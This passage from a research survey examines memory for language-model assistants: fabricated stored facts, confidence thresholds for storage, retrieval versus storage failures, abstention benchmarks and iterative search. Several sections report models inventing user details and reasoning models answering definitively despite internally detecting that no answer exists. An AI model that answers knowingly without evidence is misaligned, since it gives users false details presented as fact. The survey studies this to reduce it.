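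These rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary conversation, because some of the tasks call for invention. The rate reached 58% for descriptions of a home the user had never described, but was 27% for gift suggestions, which can build on a stated hobby. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the same models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims as incorrect. Because an extraction step is much more like listing facts with reasons than like writing a dating profile, this far lower rate counts somewhat against the view that false details enter when facts are stored.

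Invented details can still be stored if the system extracts facts from the assistant's own messages. For example, when writing a letter of recommendation for the user, the assistant might make up that she mentored junior colleagues, and the system could then record this as part of her career.

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot on how guesses accumulate. Over eight rounds of conversation, the models kept a profile of a user and updated it after each message. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, and the model removed only 0.4% of its attributes per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot had only two users, and its instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so the growth is unsurprising. It is more worrying that the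 researchers never saw a model withdraw a guess because of a contradiction, even though the instructions allowed it.

Outright invention of entries seems less common. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models rarely made up memories in normal use, but did so more often when making hundreds of updates in a row.

### Abstaining at the moment of storage

If unsupported guesses are the problem, a system can decline to store them, just as it can decline to answer. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, tested this at Meta in October 2026. Their system builds a first profile from the user's existing content before any conversation. A separate extractor for each category proposes candidate facts and gives each a confidence score. For 100 synthetic users, the extractors proposed 4,715 candidates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the source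 supported them.

The source supported 77.9% of the candidates about values and beliefs, against 96.2% of all the others. Values and beliefs made up about a fifth of the candidates but contributed more unsupported claims than all the other categories combined. Owolabi and colleagues then compared storing everything with setting a minimum confidence, either for every category or for values and beliefs alone. They tuned both minimums to give the best support while keeping at least 80% of the candidates, and tested them on different users. Coverage is the estimated share of the important facts in the source that the stored entries still express.

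| Rule | Stored entries with support | Coverage | Candidates stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 92.2% | 85.3% | 100% |
| One bar for all categories | 93.8% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| A bar for values and beliefs only | 96.0% | 83.3% | 80.3% |

The single confidence threshold reduced coverage by 15 points because it removed many well-supported facts that had low confidence scores. The threshold applied only to values reduced coverage by 2 points and removed more of the unsupported entries.

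It did so by rejecting about nine in ten of the candidate values and beliefs. These made up 21.5% of all candidates, and the rule discarded 19.7% of all candidates, every one of which had to be a value or belief. A system that stored no values or beliefs would have reached 96.2% support on the same data, so the confidence score added little to the final result. For someone building an assistant, the practical advice is to be very reluctant to store claims about a user's values or beliefs.

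The size of the gap also depends on the judge. The marking rules required stronger evidence for a value than for an interest, since enjoying an activity does not prove that someone holds a principle. On a smaller sample, GPT-5 found support for only 62.4% of the values, while Gemini had found it for 84.0%. The two judges agreed on the other categories, at about 96%. Values do seem to be the weakest category, but these tests used synthetic users and did not measure whether later answers improved.

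### How far to trust a model's confidence

Owolabi and colleagues found that, within the values category, support rose with confidence, from about 59% of the lowest-scoring candidates to about 90% of the highest-scoring. Sun and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They asked each model to audit its own claims and compared the results with a judge's. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference, 13%, but the judge found the most in its claims, 49%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60.

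The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Meta compared candidates from one system with each other. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they used each model's audits to pick out its own worse responses. Every model's audits did better than chance, scoring between 0.58 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing scores between models is less reliable, since some models label their own guesses more strictly than others do. The evidence for the reversal between models is also weak, because with only 12 models the margin of error includes zero correlation. A developer can therefore use confidence to rank one model's entries, with a threshold set for that model, but should not choose a model because it reports few guesses.

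### Storing what is useful or storing what is true

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, proposed a rival rule for what to store. It gives each candidate m a score:

**S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T**

U is a model's estimate of how useful the candidate fact will be, C is how well the conversation supports it, N is how much it differs from existing entries, R is how recent it is, and T is a bonus for types of fact that tend to last. The weights w add up to 1. The system stores the fact if its score reaches a threshold. The weights and the threshold come from examples that people labelled as worth storing or not.

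On conversations from LoCoMo, the rule kept 97% of the candidates worth storing, but only 42% of what it stored was worth storing. The type of fact, T, mattered most. Removing it lowered the F1 score, which combines those two rates, from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing C, the only part that checks for support, lowered it only to 0.568. The rule gives a bonus to preferences and statements of identity because they stay true for longer than a passing mood. It would probably give one to an entry like "User values family above career", which Meta's rule would almost certainly reject.

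Owolabi and colleagues object that when a fact is stored, nobody knows what the user will ask later, and that a fabricated fact can still look useful. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) illustrate the second point with a wrong graduation year, which is as relevant, new and recent as the right one.

The formula's term for support, C, measures shared wording. It is the overlap between the candidate and the closest passage in the conversation, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. This measure can score an entry with a false detail, such as the wrong allergen, above a correct one. If the user said "Mara is allergic to peanuts", the false entry "Mara is allergic to walnuts" shares four of five words and scores 0.8, while the correct entry "Mara cannot eat peanuts" shares only two words and scores about 0.44.

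Zhang and Li's own rule asks a model five times how strongly the conversation supports a candidate, and stores the candidate if the average is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested it with Qwen2.5-32B on real conversations with equal numbers of true and false statements added. In conversations from LoCoMo, the share of false entries among those stored fell from 50% to 34%, but the rule also rejected 42% of the true ones. In a second set of conversations, the share fell to 37%, and the rule rejected 7% of the true ones. On short artificial texts, the rule removed almost every false entry and kept every true one, so the difficulty seems to come from the loose and indirect way people talk. For the real conversations, Zhang and Li had put the true facts into the store beforehand, so the test could not measure how many answers would have been lost because of the rejections.

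### Whether a cleaner store gives fewer false answers

If most false answers came from false entries, a system that stored facts almost perfectly should rarely give a false answer. Newer results on HaluMem's medium set allow a rough check. Some systems still handle updates poorly. The one described in *TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks every change before keeping it, but it missed 48.6% of the updates. Others have largely solved the storage part of the test. Of the two small extraction models in *MemReader* (2026), one reached 95.7% extraction accuracy and the other made 94.6% of the updates correctly, far above anything in the original comparison. Yet MemOS, whose store was much less accurate, gave more correct answers and fewer false ones.

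Ha and colleagues got a similar result with MemGuard, which keeps lasting facts, single events and rules of behaviour in separate stores so that an event can't overwrite a fact. Its extraction accuracy was nearly 29 points higher than Mem0's (89.5% against 60.9%), but its rate of false answers was only about 3 points lower (16.3% against 19.2%).

MemGuard's results are not directly comparable with the older ones, because MemGuard used GPT-4.1 mini to write its answers, a weaker model than the GPT-4o used earlier, and a different model graded them. When Ha and colleagues switched MemGuard to GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, its extraction accuracy was 74.5%, so the weaker model may have hidden some of the benefit of better storage. Even so, about one answer in six was false although the store was mostly right, and *MemReader* suggests that the remaining errors may depend on the search and on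 the model that writes the reply.

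## The view that the evidence is stored but not found or read

On this view, the record usually contains the answer, but the system fails to select or use it. The remark about Mara's peanut allergy may still be stored word for word, yet the search misses it or the model overlooks it. If most of the remaining errors arise this way, cleaning up the memory store will not remove them.

Of the failures that Jiang and colleagues traced, 72% began in retrieval or answering, which gives this view some support. The view is also attractive in practice because a better search may find a detail that a poor one missed, whereas a detail dropped during extraction is lost if the system keeps only extracted facts. The possible remedies are to improve retrieval, to improve reading, and to have the model read the full history.

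### LongMemEval: the same evidence in a longer text

Wu, Wang and colleagues framed this debate with *LongMemEval* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), a benchmark of 500 questions, each with its own chat history. The questions test whether an assistant can recall a detail from one session, combine information from several sessions, keep track of changes, reason about dates, and abstain, though only 30 test abstention.

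A language model proposed questions about 164 kinds of personal detail, and people rejected or rewrote nearly all of them. The simulated users mentioned the needed facts only in passing. For example, a user who had just bought a car would ask for help with insurance. The researchers hid these sessions among unrelated ones. The shorter histories have about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and the longer ones 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts on more than 97% of a sample.

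In the most important experiment, models answered the same questions with two different inputs. GPT-4o answered 87.0% correctly when given only the sessions that contained the evidence, but 60.6% when given the whole of the shorter history. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The full history included the evidence sessions, so the models failed to use evidence they had been given, and neither storage nor search can explain the drop.

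### What ChatGPT and Coze lost

Wu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and Coze in the first two weeks of August 2024. For each of 97 questions, human annotators typed a short history of three to six sessions into each product and then asked the question in a new session. GPT-4o answered 91.8% of the questions correctly when given the full text of the histories. Using its memory feature, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Coze answered 33.0% correctly with GPT-4o and 24.7% with GPT-3.5.

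ChatGPT usually recorded a fact straight away but often altered it later when it compressed its memories (an update failure). Coze often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned indirectly (an extraction failure). This part of the study therefore supports the storage view more than the retrieval view. But the 91.8% score shows that the original conversations held the answers, so keeping the original messages makes sense under either view.

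The test did not cover abstention, because the researchers used an early version of the question set that had no abstention questions. It shows how often the products failed to recall a fact, but not whether they would have said they didn't know something the user never mentioned. OpenAI has also rebuilt ChatGPT's memory since then.

### Fact indexes, time filters and notes

For the longer histories, Wu and colleagues tested a remedy at each step. They first compared ways of dividing the record. Storing each turn separately worked better for GPT-4o than storing whole sessions. Replacing the turns with summaries or extracted facts lost information and lowered accuracy, except on questions whose answers combined information from several sessions.

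Extracted facts were more useful as an index. The system kept the original turn and added the facts to the text that the search compares with the question. If the user had written "no satay on Saturday, Mara would end up in hospital", the index might add "Mara is allergic to peanuts". This makes the message easier to find, and the answering model still reads the user's own words. A wrong fact can misdirect a search, but it doesn't reach the model as evidence. With this index, the share of evidence among the top ten results rose from 69.2% to 78.4%, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.0%. Indexing by facts alone found slightly less evidence than indexing by the original turns.

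The time filter helps with questions such as "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" The system records the dates of the events in each message. When a question arrives, a model turns "last weekend" into a range of dates, and the search skips everything outside that range. When the system stored single turns, the filter raised the share of evidence found for questions about time by 11.3% on average. The filter needs a capable model to set the range. When a user asked whether they had started the tomato or the marigold seeds first, Llama 3.1 8B limited the search to ten days in March, although the question mentioned no date. An error like this can make the search skip a fact the user did disclose.

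The third remedy, Chain-of-Note, changes how the model reads. The model first writes down the relevant information from each retrieved item and then reasons from those notes. Combined with a structured layout for the items, this improved GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 10 points, even when the researchers gave it exactly the right sessions.

Careful reading helped even when the model had all the evidence, but searching helped more. GPT-4o scored 72.0% when it searched histories of 1.5 million tokens, but only 64.0% when it read a whole 115,000-token history and took notes. Still, with the best memory design, between 40% and 50% of the remaining errors occurred after the search had found all the evidence.

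### Scores in late 2026

Scores on the shorter histories have risen a lot. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) reported 91.0% with Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. Two much simpler systems come close. *SmartSearch* (Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau, March 2026) reported 88.4% from matching words in the original messages and ranking the results. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported 87.5% with an ordinary search by meaning.

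| System | Form of the memory | Answering model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history reading | Original messages | GPT-4o | 60.6% |
| Full-history reading | Original messages | GPT-4.1 mini | 65.6% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | GPT-4.1 mini | 66.4% |
| EverMemOS | Facts and episode summaries | GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0% |
| Memora | Memories with a layer of abstract labels | GPT-4.1 mini | 87.4% |
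| Simple search by Bao and colleagues | Original messages | GPT-4.1 mini | 87.5% |
| SmartSearch | Original messages | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.4% |
| ContextFact | Facts with their context, linked to people and things | Qwen3.5-27B | 91.0% |

The best argument for the retrieval view is the gap between GPT-4.1 mini's two scores using the original messages. The model scored 65.6% when given the full history of about 115,000 tokens, and 88.4% when given about 3,400 tokens selected by SmartSearch. However, Derehag and colleagues left out the abstention questions, so their score doesn't measure whether the assistant would decline to answer when it should.

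GPT-4.1 mini dates from 2025, and better models may handle long histories better, but the problem has not disappeared. Huang and colleagues compared results from complete histories with results from only the relevant sessions, using LongMemEval and LoCoMo. On questions that involved dates or several pieces of evidence, scores were 4.6 to 17.4 points higher with only the relevant sessions.

### Finding a passage and ranking it

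SmartSearch shows that retrieval requires ranking passages as well as finding the evidence. It picks out the names, nouns and verbs in a question and collects every passage that contains one of them, giving the most weight to names. Two small models then score the passages for relevance, and the system passes on the highest-scoring ones, up to a length limit.

On LoCoMo, word matching found 98.6% of the evidence, but only 22.5% remained when the system truncated the list without ranking it first. The first useful passage was 195th in the list on average, and ranking moved it to 8th. On LongMemEval, ranking moved it from 47th to 2nd. Accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 76.8% without ranking to 91.9% in the final system, although a better prompt and a higher length limit also contributed.

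The 98.6% is less impressive because the matching returned 431 of 601 passages on average, nearly three quarters of the conversation. A search for "Mara" would likewise return everything the user ever said about Mara. Derehag and colleagues point out that people in the test conversations use names consistently. Real users write "my sister" or "she", and a search for a name would miss those messages.

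SmartSearch did worst on questions about time. On LoCoMo it answered about 80% of them correctly, compared with about 90% for EverMemOS. In most of the failures the researchers examined, the model had the right passages but put the events in the wrong order.

### Whether retrieval matters more than storage

Yuan and colleagues tried to settle this question by combining three ways of storing a conversation with three ways of searching it. GPT-5 mini answered 1,540 LoCoMo questions under each of the nine combinations, using the top five search results for each question.

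| What the system stored | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Both, with GPT-5.2 ranking the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

They concluded that retrieval matters more than storage, because average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with the combined search. That conclusion depends heavily on including keyword search, the weakest method. Moving from search by meaning to the combined search adds only 3 to 5 points, while storing original messages instead of summaries adds about 8 points with either method. With keyword search, the best and worst ways of storing are 13 points apart, well above the 3 to 8 points the researchers give for storage. The table provides about equal support for using good search and for storing original messages.

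Their analysis of failures has a similar weakness. It classes wrong answers on 11% to 46% of all questions as retrieval failures, and on only 4% to 8% as poor use of relevant evidence. But a wrong answer counts as a retrieval failure even if the store never held the fact. With the combined search, retrieval failures affected 11.4% of questions for original messages, 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries. Since the search method was the same, the extra failures for facts and summaries probably come from details that the rewriting dropped.

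Bao and colleagues compared a deliberately plain search with twelve memory systems. They cut the original chats into passages of 256 tokens, selected the 128 closest in meaning to the question, and had a second model choose the best 15. The plain search came first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and answering model. Its lead on LongMemEval was 0.13 points, less than one question in 500, and its largest lead was 5.5 points. So on recall of personal facts, the plain search matches the best complex systems without clearly beating them, and it takes much less time. On one sample, preparing the memory and running the searches took about 5 minutes, compared with 155 minutes for EverMemOS.

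Adding complexity to the plain search made it worse. On a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench, replacing the passages with extracted facts lowered the score for accurate retrieval, the part most like recalling personal details, from 67.9% to 57.3%. Giving the model 120 passages instead of 15 also lowered the overall score by nearly 15 points.

Bao and colleagues also checked how much Mem0 gained from updating its store. Fewer than 2% of its decisions on LoCoMo or LongMemEval changed or deleted an entry, and switching off updates and deletions raised its accuracy on LoCoMo from 67.4% to 69.4%. The answering model could apparently work out the current facts from a store that also kept the old ones, at least in conversations where few facts change.

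Two other experiments count against the retrieval view. On MEME, a benchmark about facts that change and depend on each other, Bao and colleagues used the known answers to pick the best evidence from everything each system had stored, which removes most of the difficulty of searching. All seven systems improved, but even without a length limit their scores were 7.6 to 29.4 points lower than with the original sessions. With a length limit, the two systems that kept original messages came closest. Huang and colleagues gave a model the complete stores of seven memory systems. On LoCoMo questions about a single fact, the model was less accurate with every store than with the plain conversation. It is therefore safe to assume that the original chats contain the evidence, but much less safe to assume this of a store of extracted facts.

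This also explains why ContextFact does well although it rewrites conversations. It stores each fact with the reasons and circumstances needed to understand it, even if the user mentioned them several messages apart. Before combining facts about the same person or thing, it checks the original messages to make sure they belong together. For Mara, it might store one entry with the allergy, the dinner that prompted the remark and a link to session 3. ContextFact is designed to solve the storage problem, and it has the highest score in the table above.

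### When reading everything beats searching

A stronger answering model can reverse the advantage of searching. On MEME, GPT-4o mini scored 39.3% with the plain search and 29.3% with the full history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer and stronger model, scored 43.2% with the search and 63.2% with the full history. The search often left out information that the stronger model could have used. But the full history still lowered its score by more than 20 points compared with the 85.5% it scored when given only the evidence it needed.

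In November 2025, researchers at Salesforce made the most direct case for having the model read the full history. *Convomem Benchmark* contains 75,336 questions and compares methods on histories of 2 to 300 conversations, mainly with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. It starts from the premise that a personal history begins empty and grows slowly. Someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks, a tenth of a million-token context window.

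On plain facts about the user, full-history reading fell from 94.7% to about 84% at 300 conversations, and Mem0 fell from 77.5% to 61%. The gap was far wider when an answer depended on six separate messages, with full-history reading at about 83% and Mem0 at 25%. It was also wide for preferences and for implicit connections, such as remembering a broken ankle when the user asks for weekend ideas. The question about Mara's birthday menu also depends on an implicit connection.

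With 300 conversations, reading the full history cost about 9 cents and took 23 seconds per reply, while Mem0 cost about a tenth of a cent and took 3 to 7 seconds. The researchers therefore suggest reading the full history for roughly the first 30 conversations and consider it workable up to about 150. They favour a mixed method between 150 and 300, and search above that. These limits depend on price and speed as much as accuracy, so they will change as models become cheaper and faster.

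In the mixed method, a model reads the history in blocks of ten conversations, notes whatever bears on the current question, and passes the notes to the answering model. Because it reads the history after the question arrives, a model asked about Mara's birthday menu could notice the peanut allergy that a word search would miss. With one implicit clue to find among 300 conversations, the method scored 70.8%, compared with 63.5% for reading everything at once. With two clues, it scored 57.7%, below the 65.5% for reading everything at once, perhaps because the clues were usually in different blocks.

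The Salesforce result seems to contradict LongMemEval, where searching already beats reading the full history at about 50 sessions. Much of the difference comes from the choice of search system. Mem0 was the only outside memory system in the Salesforce comparison, and it stores extracted facts, so its low scores may come as much from lost facts as from poor retrieval. On LongMemEval, Mem0 also barely beat reading the full history, while a good search of the original messages beat it by more than 20 points. The Gemini models may also be better than GPT-4.1 mini at reading long texts. The Salesforce study is good evidence for reading everything instead of relying on Mem0, but it doesn't show that reading everything beats a good search. Rankings can also change again as histories grow.

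### Searching again for missing evidence

Some questions need evidence that no single search would find, because the question doesn't contain the right words. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes MERA, a system for such questions that searches, checks what it has found and searches again.

MERA splits old conversations into short facts before any question arrives, keeping the speaker, date and source message with each one. In one example, a user asks on which social media platform they gained the most followers over the past month. MERA then starts a small chart of the evidence with only "social media platform", "followers growth" and "past month".

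A small model, the planner, compares the question with the chart and writes a few search requests. The first search shows that the user's Twitter followers rose from 420 to 540 and that their Facebook followers stayed at about 800. A larger model, the verifier, selects the useful results, adds them to the chart, and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. In this case it is not, because other platforms could have grown more.

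The planner then searches for Twitter and Facebook by name and repeats the broader query about the largest increase. These searches can cover the whole memory, not just the entries connected to the chart. In the third round, the search finds a mention of about 200 new TikTok followers in three weeks. The verifier adds TikTok to the chart, and in the fourth round the planner searches for TikTok directly. MERA stops when the planner or verifier classifies the evidence as sufficient, when several rounds produce nothing new, or when it reaches the round limit, which is ten by default. Here it ran out of new results after six rounds and correctly answered "TikTok".

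The researchers trained the planner by rewarding searches that found missing evidence:

**R = x[1 + p(1 − x)]**

Here x is the share of the missing evidence that a search finds, and p is the share of the total evidence that earlier rounds found. Suppose a question needs four messages and MERA already has two, so p is 0.5. A search that finds one of the other two has x = 0.5 and earns 0.625. A search that finds both earns 1, and one that finds only messages MERA already has earns nothing.

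Repeated searching found most of the evidence when there was some to find. On LoCoMo, MERA found 55.5% of the evidence in the first round and 80.5% by the end. On 101 test questions from LongMemEval, the share rose from 84.9% to 98.9%. Training the planner raised accuracy on those questions from 59.8% to 71.3%, with Qwen3-30B as verifier and answering model. That is still far below the best scores from 2026, although the models and question sets differ. In the LongMemEval run that Deng and colleagues analysed, 27 of the 31 wrong answers came after the search had found supporting evidence, so most of the remaining errors were in reading the evidence. About half of those 27 were on questions about time, and many involved faulty date calculations.

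### When there is nothing to find

When the user asks for the name of Mara's dog, which they never mentioned, more searching could help or harm. It helps because finding nothing is stronger evidence that the user never disclosed a fact when the search was thorough. Suppose again that a fifth of questions concern undisclosed facts, and that MERA's chance of finding a disclosed fact equals the share of evidence it found on LongMemEval. By the earlier formula for an empty search, the chance that the user never disclosed the fact would be 62% if MERA found nothing in the first round, and 96% if it had still found nothing by the end.

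That calculation assumes that the system never mistakes something else for the answer, but each extra round gives it another chance to make that mistake. If the verifier had a 3% chance per round of wrongly accepting a distracting memory, such as the name of a neighbour's dog, the chance of at least one such error over ten independent rounds would be 26%. The 3% rate is hypothetical, because the researchers did not measure the verifier's error rate on questions without evidence.

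MERA scored lower on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which the conversation doesn't answer, than on any other type. This gives some reason for concern, but the researchers did not compare one round of searching with several on these questions alone, so repeated searching may have raised or lowered the score.

Training could not have taught the planner what to do when there is no evidence, because every training question had supporting messages. Without any, calculating x would mean dividing by zero, so the reward would be undefined. The researchers also removed training examples in which every attempted search found nothing new. The planner therefore learned to keep looking for evidence.

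MERA's reasons for stopping don't show that a fact is absent either. In the LongMemEval run, it stopped in 80.4% of cases because it had run out of new results, although it had found nearly all the evidence. It would stop for the same reason if the user had never mentioned Mara's dog. The verifier's judgement is no more reliable. With the untrained planner on LoCoMo, 78.8% of searches ended because the verifier judged the evidence sufficient, although MERA had found only about half of it on average. Some of those judgements were right, because some questions need only part of the marked evidence.

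When MERA runs out of results, it passes whatever the verifier has accepted to the answering model, which must then either answer or decline. A developer could instead add questions without evidence to the training data and reward the planner for stopping with an empty chart.

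## The view that models answer when they should decline

However well an assistant stores and searches past sessions, it will sometimes have no evidence for an answer. MERA's repeated searches still missed some of the evidence, and no search can find a dog's name that the user never mentioned. On another view, these gaps do little harm by themselves, and the decisive fault is in the answering step, where the model fills a gap instead of reporting it. A model that answers "Biscuit" gives the user a false detail, when it could have said "I don't have a name for Mara's dog" and let the user supply it.

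If this view is right, developers should focus on getting models to decline when the fact is missing. A model that did this reliably would make any memory system safer, no matter which step had lost the fact.

### Why training and tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace guessing to the way developers train and test models. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

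Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and random errors, and a sorter has to label each one. A language model can act as the sorter by labelling a statement true whenever it gives that statement a high enough probability. This links the two error rates:

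**err ≥ 2·err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ**

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_sort is the share of the mixed statements that it labels wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make, and δ measures how badly its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays the last two terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and ordinary pretraining keeps δ low. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday sorts the candidate dates no better than chance, which puts err_sort near 50% and err near 100%. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

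Models learn to make these errors by imitating text, but the errors are avoidable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The later training that turns a model into an assistant could teach it to decline in the same way, but the usual right-or-wrong scoring discourages this because a guess never scores less than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

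They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This restates the earlier threshold rule, so a target of 75% means a loss of 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). They want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

The pretraining argument has little bearing on a memory assistant, because the name of Mara's dog is not in the training text. The scoring argument applies directly, because it doesn't depend on where a fact comes from. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also covers models that search for evidence, since right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess when the search finds nothing convincing. But they did not train a model under both kinds of scoring to see whether its behaviour changed. Telling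 an already trained model about the penalty is probably not enough, since the models that Berman and Deng and Moon tested hardly responded to it.

### Reasoning models and missing context

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how training affects abstention. It tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, a false premise, or an answer that had changed since the model's training. Others depended on personal opinion or left out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg. A model judge counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, even if it answered in part. The judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

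Models almost always abstained on one set of questions with no known answer and almost never did on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics, their speciality. The researchers had made the maths and science problems unanswerable by removing the background and leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the problem. An assistant is in much the same position when its memory search misses a fact. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention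 stayed the same or fell. More reasoning effort gave mixed results for OpenAI's o1.

The researchers also followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. The early stages, which use sample replies and comparisons between replies, raised abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention fell sharply on questions with missing context, the kind closest to a failed memory search. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered abstention overall. That fits the argument about scoring, because such a reward gives credit for right answers and never for declining.

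Some models seem to detect the gap and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found written reasoning that expressed doubt but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. This favours the view, because a model that has detected a gap may only need to learn to report it. A system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention without noticeably raising the share of abstentions that were unjustified. However, the finding about reasoning comes mainly from two open models of early 2025, so it may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

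### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of facts about the world that lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so developers can apparently reduce guessing without teaching a model many more facts.

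A results page from Artificial Analysis lists models that guess far less often, with the three lowest rates at 1%, 12% and 13%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lead on the test's overall score, which penalises wrong guesses, with 44 and 43 respectively.

A model with a low rate can still be unreliable. The lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines almost everything it doesn't know. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the other 40. Its 20 wrong answers are a quarter of all the answers it gives. If a second model answers 10 correctly and guesses wrong on a tenth of the other 90, it gives only 9 wrong answers, but they are nearly half of its total.

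Scoring has begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues wanted. In version 5.0 of the firm's overall ranking, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. With these weights, the first model in the example above gains from one more guess only if that guess is at least about 77% likely to be right. The ranking therefore penalizes guessing, although the other 85% of it comes from different tests.

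None of these rates measures how a model handles facts about its user. In AA-Omniscience, the model has to judge whether it learned something in training. In a memory assistant, it has to judge whether the retrieved text answers the question, and it might be much better at one than at the other. In the tests by Long and colleagues, Mem0 declined nearly all unanswerable questions with the old GPT-4o mini writing the replies, which suggests that even a weak model can decline when it has no evidence at all. The greater danger is probably a search that returns related text without the answer, such as complaints about a dog's vet bills when the user asks for the dog's name but never mentioned it before.

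### Answering only from retrieved records

One remedy is to restrict the model to the evidence in front of it. *REMORA*, the design for a voice assistant, sets out a procedure for this:

1. The system turns recorded speech into records. Each holds the speaker, the time, a summary, the transcribed words and a link to the source.
2. When the user asks a question, the system ranks the records by shared words, similar meaning, links to the people and things in the question, and closeness in time or place.
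3. If no record scores above a threshold, the system replies that the memory is not available.
4. Otherwise, a model writes an answer from the top records alone and shortens it.
5. If the answer does not follow from the records, the system declines. If it does, the user receives the answer with a link to the conversation it came from.

The threshold in step 3 exists only in the design. The working version has no minimum score and leaves the model to judge whether the records are sufficient. Adding a threshold would take more than choosing a number, because the working version combines its rankings by position:

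**S = Σ 1/(60 + r)**

Here r is a record's position in each ranking that includes it. A record at the top of two rankings scores 2/61, whether it matches the question well or is just the least bad match. If the user asks about Mara's dog and the store holds only the remark about Mara's peanuts, that remark could come first in every ranking and get the highest possible score. A useful threshold would have to be applied to a score that measures how well the record matches the question.

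Nobody has yet measured the procedure's benefits or drawbacks. *REMORA* comes with a test set of 250 questions, 70 of which have no answer in the conversation, but reports no results for retrieval, faithfulness to the records or abstention. In a pilot, ten people with memory difficulties each asked about something the system had never recorded. The paper does not report how often the assistant declined.

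### Training a model to report a weak memory

Declining is harder when there is no list of records to check. *Some Memories Must Fade* stores facts about the user in a small set of extra weights, which are numerical parameters attached to the open model Qwen3-1.7B. To store a fact, the system trains some of these weights on it, and more training steps leave a stronger trace. A small controller decides whether to store each fact, how strongly, and how long it should last. The trace then fades:

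**strength after t days = initial strength × e^(−t/τ)**

After 30 days, about 30% of the trace remains at the shortest setting of τ (25 days), and almost all of it remains at the longest (20,000 days).

A model with only a weak trace of a fact tends to make up a value. The researchers therefore train a second set of weights, a reader, to recognise how strong a trace is. They store random facts at different strengths and leave some locations empty. They then train the reader to output "Unknown" for an empty location, sometimes "Unknown" and sometimes the stored value for a weak trace, and always the stored value for a strong one.

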